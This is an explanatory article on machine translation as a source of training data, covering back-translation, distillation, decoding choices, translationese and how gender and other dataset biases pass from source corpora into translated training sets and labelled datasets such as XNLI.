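# Machine translation as a source of training data, and how dataset bias passes through it

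## How does machine translation become training data for another model?

Machine translation is the use of software to translate text from one language into another. It is best known as a reading aid, but developers also use it to produce training data. They put a large body of text through a translation model and train a different model on the output, which nobody needs to read. The original text is the source corpus, the model that translates it is the translation system, and any model trained on the translations is a downstream model.

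A translated dataset tends to keep the imbalances of its source corpus. Dataset bias is a systematic gap between what a dataset contains and the language or population it should represent. A Spanish dataset translated from English web pages starts with such a gap because it covers what English speakers write about. The translation system can widen that gap or add others.

Developers put up with machine-translated data because they often have no other data. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, by NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat (2026), compares two open collections of web text. FineWeb has over 14 trillion words of English, while its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb2, has 11.17 billion words of Hindi. That is more than 1,200 English words for each Hindi one, and Hindi is far from the worst case. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues,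 2026) describes a translation system that supports about 1,600 of the world's 7,000 or so languages, the widest coverage of any benchmarked system. Many tasks also need labels, which are the answers people attach to examples, such as marking a review as hostile or a reply as good. A label usually still applies after translation, so translating a labelled English example saves paying someone to label a new one.

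Machine translation output becomes training data in three forms. Sentence pairs train new translation systems. *Get away with less* (2026), a study of English–Hindi data, includes English sentences generated from Hindi originals, a method called back-translation. Labelled and instruction data teach a model a task or how to answer requests. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA translated English worked examples in mathematics, code and science into Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese. Pretraining text is the large body of text a language model learns from before it is trained on any specific task. In *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues translated one sample of English web pages into 36 languages and got about 4.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

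### One passage through the pipeline

In the invented passage "The doctor read the chart. She called the lab," the reader doesn't learn the doctor's gender until the second sentence. A Spanish translation has to mark it from the first word, using *el doctor* for a man or *la doctora* for a woman.

*Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple pipeline. Its source text is a random sample of about 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages that an automatic classifier rated as educational. A passage on a page about how hospitals work is therefore more likely to be included than the same passage in a rambling forum post.

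Next, a standard tool cut each page into sentences, and for this passage the cut does the damage. "The doctor read the chart" and "She called the lab" are now two unrelated inputs. The translation system was NLLB-200-1.3B, one of a family of Meta models covering 200 languages; Wang and colleagues picked a small one on purpose, to see how rough the translation could be and still be useful. It handles each sentence alone. Nothing in the first marks the doctor as a woman, so the likely output is *El doctor leyó el historial*. The second becomes *Ella llamó al laboratorio*. A script then puts the sentences back in order, line breaks intact:

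*El doctor leyó el historial. Ella llamó al laboratorio.*

Either sentence would pass on its own. Together they describe a male doctor and a woman who has wandered in from nowhere.

Many pipelines then filter the translations. For twelve of their languages, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat had a language model compare every translation with its English source and score it from 0 to 100. They kept translations that scored at least 75, sent the rest back for rewriting with the model's comments, and scored them again. About 95% of the English material was kept in the end. *MERIT* (2026), a project on translation between Chinese and low-resource languages (those with little digital text), filters sentence pairs using a cut-off based on statistical scores, semantic scores and quality estimation. Quality estimation rates a translation automatically without a human reference translation. Filtering can be drastic,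 as in *Get away with less*, which cuts 8 million English–Hindi pairs to 1.8 million. But *El doctor* can pass a filter that checks one sentence at a time, because it is a valid translation on its own.

In the last step, the downstream model trains on the Spanish text by predicting each next token and adjusting its weights when it is wrong. It never receives the English, so it cannot recover the doctor's gender, and the translation becomes one more example of a masculine doctor in its training data.

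Longer inputs help with this because a translator given both sentences can write *La doctora*, though it may not. In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues gave chunks of several sentences to Mistral-7B, a general language model. They kept the chunks short because earlier work had found that such models drop information when they rephrase more than about 300 tokens. By 2026, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat were translating whole documents of up to 4,096 tokens. Idahl and colleagues' sentence splitter merges segments shorter than 256 characters because evenly sized inputs run faster, but this would probably also have kept the doctor and her pronoun together.

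### How the translator picks its words

A neural translation system holds no list of finished translations. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) sets it out, at each step the system gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the source sentence and the output so far. The probability of a whole translation *y* of a source sentence *x* is the product of the steps:

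P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Decoding means choosing an output from these probabilities. Ideally this would be the most probable translation, but nobody can check all the candidates, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁵ strings of just ten tokens. The usual compromise is beam search. As the review *Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes it, beam search keeps *k* partial translations, extends each by every possible next token, and keeps the best *k* of the results. It repeats this until *k* translations are complete or the length limit is reached. With *k* = 1 this is greedy search, which takes the most likely token at each step and never revises an earlier choice.

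Suppose that for "The doctor read the chart" the system gives *El* a probability of 0.65 and *La* 0.35. After *El* it gives *doctor* 0.6 and *médico* 0.4; after *La*, *doctora* 0.8 and *médica* 0.2. Multiplying out:

| Opening | Probability |
|---|---|
| El doctor | 0.39 |
| La doctora | 0.28 |
| El médico | 0.26 |
| La médica | 0.07 |

A beam of two keeps both *El doctor* and *La doctora*. If the rest of the sentence is equally likely either way, beam search chooses *El doctor*, the more probable opening, every time it translates this sentence. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to its probability, so about 35 translations in 100 would have a woman doctor. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities used in sampling. At 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities, and as the temperature falls towards 0, sampling approaches greedy search.

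Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, measured the difference between beam search and sampling on German-to-English translation. To compare the methods at equal quality, they stopped training the beam-search model early, so that both versions scored 16.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Where the human translation had "she", sampling produced it 35% of the time and beam search 4%. The beam-search model had seen only a third of its training data, which may well exaggerate the gap. But in fully trained models, beam search still shifted pronouns towards whichever gender was more common in the training data. *To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (2024) finds that beam search also varies sentence structure less than human translators do, while sampling varies it more.

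Developers used beam search anyway because it scores better. In the 2020 experiment, the fully trained model scored 14 BLEU points higher with beam search than with sampling. Developers have since made different choices. Wang and colleagues used a beam size of 1, and Idahl and colleagues used 4 for their smaller models, while NVIDIA and AI4Bharat sampled at temperature 1, excluding only the least likely tokens. Sampling appealed to them for its variety, and also because the same model at temperature 0 repeated itself endlessly in Bodo, Manipuri and Santali in their tests of plain-text output.

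### Dedicated translators and language models

A dedicated translation model usually has two parts, an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. It learns from a parallel corpus, which is a set of texts paired with their translations. A translation-tuned language model is first trained to predict general text, then trained further on translation. According to *ReMova* (2026), a study of English–Belarusian translation, systems built on language models became competitive in 2023 at WMT, the field's annual competition, and fine-tuned ones began to beat the standard encoder-decoder models in 2024. Language models without fine-tuning had lagged in low-resource languages.

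Idahl and colleagues translated the same documents with both kinds of model. Their dedicated models, mostly from the OPUS-MT collection, have 75 to 230 million parameters, and the translation-tuned Tower+ models have 9 or 72 billion. Native speakers of seven languages rated the larger Tower+ model best in every language and OPUS-MT roughly level with general-purpose language models, but the trial was small (ten documents, one rater per language). Tower+ took about 3.1 million GPU-hours and covered at most 16 languages, while the dedicated models covered all 36.

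Whether a specialised translation model beats a general one depends on the language. Alastruey and colleagues report that their translation models of 1 to 8 billion parameters match or beat a general model of 70 billion. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), however, the translation-tuned language models did worse than the general one, and a model tuned mainly on ten well-resourced languages could write hardly anything but English. Tuning seems to help the languages it includes and may harm the others. The model with the higher sentence-level score may also not be the better one for translating documents. IndicTrans2, a dedicated translation model, averaged 53.8 on a 100-point sentence test across twelve Indian languages, compared with 49.6 for the general-purpose Gemma-4-31B. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat chose Gemma for those languages because it handled complete documents better,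 but they have not published the document-level figures.

### Native text and translationese

Native text is text first written in its own language, rather than translated into it. A machine translation into Hindi in Devanagari letters is native-script text, but it is not native text. Even when every sentence is correct, translated text differs from native text in regular ways, called translationese. Idahl and colleagues list a narrower vocabulary, sentence structure that follows the source language, and fewer idioms. The *Ella* in the doctor passage is an example. Spanish verbs usually make the subject clear without a pronoun, so a Spanish writer would normally put *Llamó al laboratorio*, but the translation includes *Ella* because English needs a "she". One such pronoun is harmless, but a downstream model trained on billions of them will learn to add them too.

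### Where bias gets in

The process starts with a source corpus. Idahl and colleagues say theirs favours factual prose and formal registers over spoken, dialectal and local writing, and that its names and idioms stay tied to an English frame of reference after translation. Source text can also be machine-generated. About two-fifths of the planned sample for the Indian-language corpus came from question-and-answer text that a model had generated from web pages.

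The translation system reproduces patterns from its own training data, which has different gaps from the text being translated. Large multilingual collections over-represent formal and religious writing, according to Alastruey and colleagues. The English sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender, so the 0.65 probability for *El doctor* reflects how doctors appeared in the system's training data. When beam search decodes from these probabilities, it can choose the preferred form every time.

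Filters meant to remove bad translations can also introduce bias. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) tested quality-estimation metrics on pairs of translations that differed only in gender. Most of the metrics scored the feminine version lower, even where the context made clear that it was correct. A filter using such a metric might therefore discard a correct translation such as *La doctora*. *FairQE* (2026) proposed a multi-agent framework to reduce this bias. Filters also miss errors, because even a common error may have little effect on the score that decides which translations are kept. When NVIDIA and AI4Bharat changed one instruction to their translator, wrongly converted digits in formulas and code fell from 1,012 to 607, but the average quality score rose only from 96.0 to 96.1.

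### Copying, loss and amplification

Translation can copy, lose or amplify a pattern in the source text. If a pattern is copied, it keeps the same strength, so if 30% of the doctors in the English are women, 30% are women in the Spanish. Loss removes something the source contained, as when a female doctor becomes *doctor* instead of *doctora*, or when "big", "large" and "huge" all become *grande*. Amplification makes the pattern stronger, as when 30% of the doctors in the data are women but only 10% are in the output. Loss and amplification often occur together, since each missing *doctora* adds to the masculine majority. Loss can be found by comparing a sentence with its translation, but measuring amplification requires counting across many sentences.

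Amplification also has to be measured against a baseline, and studies choose different ones. Strictly, a model amplifies a pattern when the pattern is stronger in its output than in its training data. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) cites evidence that Google Translate's output exaggerated gender bias relative to actual demographic data. That distortion is real, but it doesn't establish that the system amplified bias. If women already made up a smaller share of doctors in the training text than in hospitals, copying that text faithfully would produce the same result.

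## How do translation models make data for training other translation models?

Translation models learn from sentences paired with their translations, but most languages have far more untranslated text than translated pairs. Developers create more pairs by running the untranslated text through an existing translation system. The new model then learns to produce one half of each pair from the other. It picks up many more of the existing system's faults when the machine-translated half is the output than when it is the input.

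### Back-translation

In back-translation, the machine-made half is the input. The method predates neural translation. *Explaining and Generalizing Back-Translation through Wake-Sleep* (2018) traces it to 2009, when translation systems still pieced sentences together from stored phrases. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, brought it to neural models. To build an English-to-German model, they took four steps:

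1. They trained a reverse model, from German to English, on 4.2 million human-translated pairs.
2. They had the reverse model translate 3.6 million sentences of German news into English, which took about a week on one graphics card.
3. They paired each machine-made English sentence with its German original.
4. They trained the English-to-German model on these pairs mixed with the human-translated ones.

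The source corpus here is the German news. The new model reads machine English but learns to write native German.

On a 2015 news test, the new pairs raised the model's score from 22.8 to 25.7 BLEU. Averaged over two years of news tests, they raised the neural model's score by 2.9 points but a phrase-based model's by only 0.7. For Turkish to English, which started with just 320,000 human-translated pairs, the gain averaged 2.7 points. Those models are long obsolete, but developers still use the method.

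Sennrich and colleagues achieved some of the Turkish gain, 1.7 points, without new text, by back-translating only the English half of the pairs they already had. They think a second version of each input made the small training set harder to memorise. Translation models also build rare words out of fragments, and the result sometimes isn't a real word. In the German experiment, back-translation raised the share of natural German words among those built this way from about 75% to 83%.

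### Why errors in the input do less harm

For an input sentence *x* and an output sentence *y*, training tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x) + log P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) + …]

Every term scores a word of *y*. The input *x* appears only as a condition, so training teaches the model to write sentences like *y*, not *x*.

A Spanish-to-English model will probably translate the native Spanish sentence *La doctora leyó el historial* as "The doctor read the chart", which loses the doctor's gender. The pair still trains a new English-to-Spanish model to write a correct Spanish sentence about a woman doctor. If a translation system instead starts from the English sentence and writes *El doctor*, the new model learns to write *El doctor*.

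Errors in the input can still cause mistranslations. If the reverse model mistranslated *historial* as "story", the new model would learn to write *historial* for "story", and some of its translations would be wrong, though still well-formed Spanish. Leaving the input blank is much less effective. When Sennrich and colleagues replaced the machine-made English with a dummy symbol, the gain shrank to about half a point. With too many blank inputs, the model began to ignore its input altogether.

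They also measured how much back-translation quality mattered. Their worst back-translations scored 22.3 BLEU and their best 28.3, but the models trained on them scored 26.0 and 26.6. Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, later compared back-translation with forward translation, where the machine-made text is the output the model learns to produce. For Finnish to English, a back-translation system that was 9 points better improved the final model by 1.1 points, while a forward-translation system only 6 points better improved it by 2.

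A somewhat weak back-translation system can still produce useful training data, but only up to a point. For Estonian, only 0.9 million human-translated pairs were available, and the weaker back-translation system scored 12 BLEU. Replacing it with one that scored 18 raised the final model's score by 4.7 points. So the quality of the back-translation system matters most when developers have the least human-translated data to use instead.

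### Forward translation and distillation

In forward translation, an existing model translates text from the input language, and the new model is trained to reproduce the translations. This is also called self-training, because the two models often have the same design and the same human-translated data. Idahl and colleagues also translated in this direction to make their 36-language corpus.

Sequence-level distillation uses forward translation to produce smaller models. Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for translation, distinguishes two main ways to imitate the teacher's output. In word-level distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each step. In sequence-level distillation, it trains on the teacher's finished translations as if they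 were correct answers.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced the sequence-level method. They trained a teacher, ran beam search on the input half of its training set, and trained the student on the results in place of the human translations. Ideally the student would learn from every possible translation, weighted by the probability Q that the teacher gives it:

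loss = −Σ Q(y | x) log P(y | x), summed over all possible translations *y*

Nobody can compute that sum, so Kim and Rush kept a single term, the translation *ŷ* that beam search found:

loss ≈ −log P(ŷ | x)

The student's training data leaves out every other translation to which the teacher gave some probability. In the doctor example, a student would train only on *El doctor*. A later section covers whether distilled models are more gender-biased in practice.

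The method worked very well as measured by BLEU, the usual metric. For English to German, the teacher had 221 million parameters and scored 19.5. A student with 84 million parameters scored 17.6 when trained on human translations and 19.0 when trained on the teacher's. With greedy search, training on the teacher's translations raised the student's score from 14.7 to 18.9, and the student ran about ten times faster than the teacher did with beam search.

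The distilled student scored higher against the human translations than the student trained on them, but its range of translations was narrower. On average, the student trained on human translations gave its own greedy output 0.9% of the total probability, while the distilled student gave its own 16.9%. Perplexity on human translations, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose from 8.2 to 22.7 after distillation.

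### Beam search, sampling and noise

Beam search also makes back-translations less varied, though there it affects the input of the model being trained. In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2018) tested several alternatives to plain beam search for English-to-German translation. They trained on 5.2 million human-translated pairs plus 24 million back-translated sentences of German news. One alternative was to corrupt the beam-search output by deleting a tenth of the words, replacing another tenth with a filler symbol, and shuffling the rest by up to three places.

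The scores below are averages over five years of news tests. The perplexities come from a separate test that used a language model trained on human-written English. That model had a perplexity of 75 on other human-written English.

| How they made the English input | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No back-translations | 31.0 | – |
| Beam search | 31.8 | 72 |
| Sampling from the ten likeliest tokens | 32.9 | 87 |
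| Unrestricted sampling | 33.5 | 500 |
| Beam search plus noise | 33.4 | 2,824 |

Translations made with sampling or added noise were better training data than those made with beam search, even though no editor would accept them. Edunov and colleagues argue that beam search produces English so regular that the new model fits it quickly and then has little left to learn. Sampling and noise expose the model to a wider range of inputs. Sampling also adds content that isn't in the original. One sampled translation of a German sentence about fairness began with "Mr President", which the German doesn't contain. The reverse model's training data included European Parliament debates, so the phrase probably came from there.

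Beam search works better than sampling when data is scarce. Sampling still beat beam search with 640,000 human-translated pairs, but beam search won with 80,000. At that size, the reverse model scored only 13.5 BLEU, compared with 28.3 when trained on the full dataset. A weak model spreads its probability over many wrong words. Sampling often picks these words, while beam search favors the most likely words overall.

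*Exploring Diversity in Back Translation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2022) gives an example from Icelandic. The original sentence says that the Germans have taken control and aim to found a great state. The beam search translation begins "The Germans have taken custody", which is clumsy but related. A sampled translation reads "The Germz governmentregluru has committed suicide, intending to organise a major state."

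Random sampling sometimes picks absurd tokens. *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) attributes this partly to label smoothing, a training technique that reserves a little probability for every token in the vocabulary. The study got better results by turning label smoothing off or by sampling only from likelier tokens. Edunov and colleagues had found restricted sampling slightly worse than unrestricted sampling, so the best setting seems to depend on the model.

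### Tagging the machine-made half

Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, suspected that noise helps by labelling the back-translated inputs rather than by adding variety. Scrambled English is easy to recognise, so a model can learn to treat back-translated pairs differently from human-translated ones. If that is why noise helps, a plain label should work just as well. They left the back-translations intact and put one reserved token, the tag, at the start of each machine-made input.

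In a test on English-to-German translation, the training data contained 5 million human-translated pairs and 24 million back-translated ones. Ordinary back-translation averaged 33.1 BLEU. Adding noise to the back-translated text raised the average to 34.7, and tagging it instead raised the average to 34.8. Using both did not raise the score further.

Their most convincing experiment added noise to the human-translated inputs too. This kept the variety, but noise no longer distinguished the back-translated pairs from the human-translated ones. The score dropped to 32.1, below ordinary back-translation, and adding a tag to the back-translated pairs raised it to 33.5. Noise also lowered the score by about a point when a model trained on back-translations alone. These results are strong evidence against the idea that noise helps by adding variety. They didn't run the same tests on sampling, where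 variety may still matter.

Back-translated pairs improve the model's German because their output is native text. But their machine-made input follows the German too closely, so the model also learns to translate word for word and to copy words it should translate. The tag helps because the model can associate these habits with it, and developers then leave it off when they use the model.

A model still learns the patterns of back-translated text when a tag marks that text in training. When Caswell and colleagues added the tag to ordinary test sentences, the model's BLEU score fell by 2.9 points. The share of output words copied from the input rose from 8.9% to 10.7%, close to the 11.4% overlap in the back-translated data.

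*Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) offers another interpretation, in which the tag on back-translated pairs marks output that was originally written in the target language. The output in human-translated pairs may itself be a translation. Both interpretations could be true, since a back-translated pair has a machine-made input and an output originally written in the target language.

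Untagged back-translation can harm a model that already has plenty of data. For English to French, with 41 million human-translated pairs, ordinary back-translation lowered the average score from 32.8 to 29.2, while tagged back-translation raised it to 34.1. Caswell and colleagues ran each version once and didn't tune it, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Tags on forward translations made no real difference, perhaps because their flaws are in the output, which the model is supposed to learn.

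### Repeated rounds

A better English-to-German model can produce better training data for the German-to-English model, and vice versa. Iterative back-translation alternates between the two. Each model translates native text into the other's input language, and the other trains on the resulting pairs. *A Hybrid Approach for Improved Low Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2020) points out that this requires native text in both languages, whereas a single round needs it only in the output language. Developers can retrain both models from scratch in each round, or update them after every small batch, as in *Dynamic Data Selection and Weighting for Iterative Back-Translation* (2020).

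Better back-translations don't always produce a better final model. Caswell and colleagues used one round of back-translation to improve their Romanian-to-English model from 31.9 to 37.3 BLEU, then used the improved model to redo the back-translations for English to Romanian. The new data didn't improve results with ordinary back-translation, but it raised the score by 0.7 BLEU with tagged back-translation. For English to German, better back-translations didn't improve results even with tagging.

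Each round pairs machine-translated input with native text as the target output, so the models never learn to reproduce their own sentences. A later section covers the problem of models that do, because they are trained on the output of earlier models.

### How the test changes the verdict

For years, back-translation looked clearly better than forward translation, partly because of how the tests were made. In a standard French–English news test, some sentences come from French newspapers, and their English references are human translations. Others come from English newspapers, so the French input is a human translation and the reference is the English original.

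Bogoychev and Sennrich separated the two groups. They trained French-to-English models on 35.8 million human-translated pairs, with or without tens of millions of machine-made ones. Four native English speakers also rated the fluency of a sample of the translations from 1 to 5. The BLEU scores are averages over six years of tests.

| Training data | BLEU, French originals | BLEU, English originals | Fluency, French originals | Fluency, English originals |
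|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-translated pairs only | 37.3 | 35.2 | 3.87 | 3.96 |
| With back-translation | 36.0 | 39.5 | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| With forward translation | 38.0 | 33.6 | 3.60 | 3.70 |

Back-translation trains a model on translated French and native English, which is also what the test sentences from English newspapers contain. Forward translation trains it on native French and translated English, which matches the sentences from French newspapers. Each method gets the best BLEU score on the group that matches its training data, but on the other group it scores lower than a model trained without the extra data.

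People normally use machine translation on native text, so the French originals are the more realistic test. Forward translation scores better on BLEU for these sentences, but the raters scored the models about equally on accuracy and found the back-translation model the most fluent and the forward-translation model the least. BLEU compares the output with a human translation, so a model can gain points if its output resembles a translator's style. The ratings are probably the better guide, though the raters agreed with one another only weakly on fluency.

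Topic matters as well as style. French newspapers cover local news such as elections in Quebec, while the English ones in these tests mostly cover American and international news. To separate the two effects, Bogoychev and Sennrich took English news that people had translated into French and machine-translated it back into English, which produced text with English topics in a translated style. They then tested two language models on this text, one trained on native English news and one on English machine-translated from French news. The model trained on translations should have predicted the text better if only style mattered, and the other model should have done better if only topic mattered. Their perplexities were almost the same, at 99.7 and 98.0, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

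Edunov and colleagues also tested the effect of topic. Starting from 640,000 human-translated pairs, they added either more human-translated pairs or back-translations of the same German sentences. The back-translations produced 83% of the gain from the added human-translated pairs on a news test, but only 67% on a mixed test of parliamentary and web text. Back-translated news did almost as well as human-translated pairs on the news test but clearly worse on the mixed one. The choice of source corpus for back-translation therefore affects which subjects the new model will handle well.

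### FineTranslations

In January 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, released FineTranslations, a dataset made by back-translating a web-scale corpus. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026), it contains over a trillion tokens and pairs English with more than 500 languages. Hugging Face translated the non-English web pages in FineWeb2 into English with Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose Google model.

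The main aim is to improve translation from English, which is still weak for many low-resource languages. Someone building an English-to-Icelandic model would use Gemma's English as the input and the Icelandic web text as the output. Sennrich and colleagues did the same with German news, but they first had to train a German-to-English model, whereas here one general model, Gemma, translated every language. The output is native text unless the web page was itself a translation.

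To make FineTranslations, Hugging Face processed up to 50 billion tokens per language. It selected text with quality classifiers where they were available and at random elsewhere, and it screened for toxic text and spam before translating. It gave Gemma chunks of up to 512 tokens, with a sliding window to carry context from one chunk to the next. To limit religious and encyclopedic text, Hugging Face left out every language whose score for Bible and Wikipedia content was 0.5 or higher. This reduces domain skew by removing whole languages, most likely ones with little other text online. The source corpus covers over 1,000 languages, according to its catalogue entry, *Fineweb-2*, so up to half of them are missing from FineTranslations, though other filters may have removed some.

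For languages with too little native text, *TopXGen* (2025) has a language model write text in them and then back-translates it into English. The method relies on models translating more accurately into well-resourced languages than out of them. In tests on ten languages, including Hausa, Nepali and Somali, the resulting data worked about as well as human-translated datasets. But the text the new translation model learns to produce is no longer native, so it can pick up any mistakes the language model makes in that language.

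Translation data and pretraining data increasingly come from the same projects. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a 30-trillion-token web collection, reports work on sentence pairs for 28 language pairs and on synthetic pretraining text for underrepresented languages. Hugging Face also pretrained English models on only the translated half of FineTranslations. They performed about as well as models trained on the English FineWeb, though InfoQ gives no scores. This use loses the protection of back-translation, because the downstream model learns to write Gemma's English. Hugging Face says this English keeps much of the originals' cultural detail, so it may cover subjects that English web pages rarely do.

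## How is translation used to build labelled and instruction datasets in new languages?

Most tasks other than translation need labelled examples. When developers translate a labelled dataset, they usually copy the labels unchanged. This works only if the translation preserves whatever the label depends on.

### Translate-train and translate-test

*XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways to use machine translation when all the labelled training data is in English. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

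In translate-train, developers machine-translate the English training set into the new language and train a classifier on the result. In translate-test, they train the classifier on the original English set, then machine-translate each user's input into English before classifying it. Translate-train meant building one classifier per language, while translate-test requires a translation system running whenever anyone uses the classifier.

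To test both, Conneau and colleagues collected 7,500 new English pairs and paid professionals to translate them into 14 other languages. Their best classifier got 73.7% of the English test pairs right. Translate-test scored higher than translate-train in all 14 other languages, with 70.4% against 68.3% in French and 59.3% against 56.6% in Urdu.

An invented pair shows what each method does with a translation error:

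| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | The doctor read the chart before she called the lab. | La doctora leyó el historial antes de llamar al laboratorio. |
| Hypothesis | The doctor read the chart. | El doctor leyó el historial. |
| Label | Entailment | Entailment (copied) |

The system translates the two sentences separately. It uses *La doctora* in the premise because of the word "she", but the hypothesis doesn't indicate the doctor's gender, so it uses the more likely *El doctor*. The Spanish premise is now about a woman and the hypothesis about a man, so a Spanish speaker labelling the pair from scratch would probably choose contradiction.

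With translate-train, this pair goes into the training set and teaches the Spanish classifier to label a gender mismatch as entailment. With translate-test, the classifier trains on the English pair, whose label is correct. But if a Spanish user enters the two Spanish sentences, they are translated as "The doctor read the chart before calling the lab" and "The doctor read the chart", and the classifier predicts "entailment", which is wrong for the Spanish sentences. A better translation system would fix translate-test immediately, whereas the translate-train classifier would need new data and retraining.

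### Labels that stop fitting

Conneau and colleagues found a case in their Chinese test data where translation changed the correct label. In the English pair, "standing" entailed "upright", but the Chinese translation of "upright" meant "sitting upright", so the entailment became a contradiction. They had trouble finding such examples and concluded that they were rare. They also had two bilingual annotators label English and French samples from scratch, and the annotators recovered the original label for 85% of the English examples and 83% of the French ones. With only a hundred examples per annotator in each language, this check could easily miss a drop of a few percentage points, and it covers professional translation, not machine translation. *Baselines and test data for cross-lingual inference* (2017) used a more careful method on a smaller set. Human experts translated 1,332 pairs into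 four languages, and annotators then verified the copied labels.

Translation preserves labels for attitude less reliably than labels for logic. Conneau and colleagues cite a study in which people rated the sentiment of Arabic sentences differently from that of their English translations, mostly for cultural reasons. Toxicity labels have the same problem. English speakers use "snowflake" as an insult, but a literal Spanish translation, *copo de nieve*, refers only to snow. If the translated sentence keeps its abusive label, a classifier learns to flag a harmless phrase.

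In many question-answering datasets, the label is a span, the exact stretch of the passage that answers the question. Its position changes in translation, so developers have to find it again. One method puts special symbols around the answer before translating and looks for them afterwards. *mMARCO* (Bonifacio, Jeronymo and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier project where this worked so inconsistently that the researchers discarded a considerable part of the dataset. Another method is word alignment, which automatically matches the words of a sentence to those of its translation. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) used it in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* and dropped the few questions where no word of the answer had a match.

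### Why translated training data raises scores on translated tests

By 2020, translate-train had overtaken translate-test. XLM-R, a model pretrained on 100 languages, averaged 82.4% on XNLI after training on machine-translated data in all the test languages. RoBERTa, an English model, averaged 77.8% on machine-translated tests. Artetxe and colleagues found that training the model in the language of the test, the usual explanation for translate-train's advantage, was not the main reason for it.

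Inference models tend to use a shortcut, predicting entailment when a hypothesis reuses many words from its premise. In the doctor example, all five words of the English hypothesis also appear in the premise, but in the Spanish version, the hypothesis contains *doctor* and the premise doesn't. XNLI's professional translators also translated premises and hypotheses separately, so they sometimes chose different words for the same thing. The translated tests therefore have less word overlap than the original English data used to train the model.

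Artetxe and colleagues made several versions of the English training set. They translated some into Spanish or Finnish and back into English, which paraphrased every sentence, and left others in machine-translated Spanish or Finnish. They always gave a repeated sentence the same translation, so no version had more distinct sentences than the original. They also wrote a test set from scratch, with 2,490 pairs based on Spanish websites and hypotheses by native speakers. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs. The XNLI columns also average over 15 languages.

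| Training set | RoBERTa, XNLI machine-translated into English | XLM-R, XNLI in each language | XLM-R, native Spanish test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 77.7 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| English, via Spanish | 81.7 | 83.1 | 81.4 |
| English, via Finnish | 82.3 | 83.2 | 80.8 |
| Machine-translated Spanish | – | 82.9 | 81.3 |
| Machine-translated Finnish | – | 83.4 | 81.1 |

XLM-R had its best XNLI average after training on data translated into Finnish, which is not one of XNLI's languages. So the gain came mostly from training on translated text, whatever its language. On a test set originally written in Spanish, the differences were only a few tenths of a point, which is within the usual variation between runs. The gain returned when professionals translated that test set into English. RoBERTa scored 78.7% on the translation after training on the original English data, and 80.5% after training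 on the same data translated into Finnish and back.

The models' answers fit this explanation. Each label applied to a third of the XNLI pairs, but in the 14 translated languages, XLM-R trained on the original English data chose entailment for only 27.0% and neutral for 37.8%. When trained on the same data translated into Finnish and back, it chose entailment for 33.1% and neutral for 32.9%. Artetxe and colleagues shifted each model's scores until it chose each label a third of the time. This raised the accuracy of RoBERTa trained on the original English from 77.7% to 80.6%, but that of the version trained on the Finnish round trip by only half a point. Too few entailment answers therefore account for about half of the gap between the two versions. Artetxe and colleagues used the test labels to set these shifts, so the adjusted accuracies help diagnose the problem but are not a fair measure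 of performance.

Training on translated data made the models better on some tests and worse on others. After training on English data translated into Finnish and back, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 80.6% on English tests that use word overlap to mislead models. Its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 56.6% on pairs that depend on opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", and from 65.7% to 57.2% on numerical reasoning. Artetxe and colleagues point out that the original English could be the faulty dataset, since researchers usually regard the link between word overlap and entailment as spurious. By that standard, translation reduced a dataset bias, though the model also lost some real ability.

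The effect was much smaller in question answering. With machine-translated tests, a round trip through Spanish raised RoBERTa's score for matching the correct answer from 61.8 to 62.4. The people who translated those tests had seen each question together with its answer or the text around it, which probably kept the wording more consistent. Developers can likewise translate all parts of a training example together.

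### Paraphrases and search

Some labels are easier to preserve in translation because they apply to whole sentences or passages. Wieting and Gimpel (2017) built *ParaNMT-50M*, a collection of English paraphrases, from a corpus of over 51 million Czech–English sentence pairs, many of them film subtitles. They translated the Czech into English with an existing neural model and paired each translation with the English sentence already in the corpus. The implied label is that the two sentences mean the same thing, as in "it was good in spite of the taste" and "despite the flavor, it felt good". The translation took over 10,000 GPU-hours.

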